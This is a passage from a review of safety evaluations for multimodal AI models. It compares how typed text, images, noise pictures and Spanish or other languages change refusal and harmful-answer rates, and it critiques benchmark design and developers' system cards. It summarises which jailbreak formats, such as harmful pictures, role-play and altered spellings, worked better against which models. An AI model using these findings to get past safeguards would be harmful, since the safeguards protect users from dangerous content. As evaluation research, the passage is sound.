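| Qwen Omni | 30.5 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 34.8 | −3.0 |

For Claude and GPT-5, the combined effect of language and images is close to the sum of their separate effects. More broadly, language affects some models differently from others. The most vulnerable model was Pixtral in English but Qwen Omni in Spanish.

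Ford and colleagues argue that stricter or more lenient Spanish raters can't explain this reversal, because a uniform difference in standards would shift every model's ratings the same way. That holds for a uniform difference, but raters could also differ in how they treat particular kinds of response, such as harmful advice that opens with a warning, and models produce those kinds at different rates. Raters agreed at similar rates within each panel (70.7% in English and 73.7% in Spanish), but that doesn't show that the two panels used the same standard.

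The image versions also mix three designs. In 211 scenarios, harmful text came with a harmless picture. In 89, the image contained the text, and in 63, a harmful picture came with a harmless or ambiguous caption. Ford and colleagues found that attacks using harmful pictures became more effective in Spanish (odds ratio 1.58), while role-play attacks became less effective (0.45). They conclude that linguistic and visual safety failures work through separate mechanisms. The ratings are consistent with that, but they measure behaviour rather than the mechanisms behind it, and differences between raters or in how well each attack translated could contribute to the results.

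### Developers' system cards

Developers publish safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. These results mostly compare models, which requires a different design from comparing formats.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on disallowed requests that combine text and images. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison holds the format fixed and varies the model. Subtracting these image scores from the card's text scores wouldn't isolate the effect of format, because the main text tests use difficult conversations based on real use. OpenAI built those text tests around cases that its existing models handled badly.

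The same card contains an example of selection bias. Its fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those earlier models to score lower. CSR-Bench's selection of pairs biases its format comparison in the same way.

OpenAI ran its text and jailbreak tests without the additional safeguards in the finished product, so the results describe the model rather than what users get. Results also depend on the system prompt. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did better with the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt.

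Readers can misread independent reports in the same way. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers language, image and multilingual tests under what it calls a "unified protocol". The project page, XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, lists a safe rate of 92.14% for GPT-5.2 on the image-and-text tests and scores as low as 44% on memes with culturally specific harm. Tests can use the same protocol without using the same requests, so the low meme scores could come from the cultural knowledge those items require rather than their format.

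A developer could answer the format question with little extra work by presenting one set of seed requests as typed text, images and recorded speech, then publishing all four outcomes for each version. Harmless requests would go through the same steps.

### Findings that hold across designs

Showing a plain English request as an image had a small effect on most of the larger models. In Derner and Batistič's study, it changed the rate of harmful answers by between −7 and +4 points. In MUSE, it changed refusals by at most 4 points for every model except GPT-4o, whose result depends on the scoring. But smaller models in VISAFE-EVAL had much larger drops in refusals, and prompts worded to defeat refusals often worked less well as images.

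Attaching a picture to a request can change a model's safety behaviour even if the picture is unrelated. This happened with blank images, VISAFE-EVAL's photographs and the random noise in Lingua-SafetyBench. The direction of the change depends on the model, so no standard correction could remove the effect.

No format or language is the most dangerous for every model. The worst combination in Omni-SafetyBench varied between models, Pixtral and Qwen Omni swapped ranks between English and Spanish, and Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that English was the least safe language for 22 of their 61 configurations. These studies used different requests, judges and statistical methods, so a single shared flaw is unlikely to explain this variation.

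Counting refusals is also a poor way to measure harmful answers in every kind of format comparison. In Bin Safi's study, altered spellings replaced refusals with off-topic text. In MUSE, GPT-4o refused fewer image requests but never fully complied. In Omni-SafetyBench, adding a third format raised both Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals, from 55.8% to 66.8%, and its harmful answers, from 9.3% to 11.3%.

It is less clear how language and image interact. In one study, moving the words of the request into an image increased harmful answers more in Slovenian than in English. In another, keeping the words as text and attaching an image of random noise increased harmful answers more in English and Chinese than in the other languages. Running both designs on the same translated requests and models would show whether the difference in design explains the opposite results.
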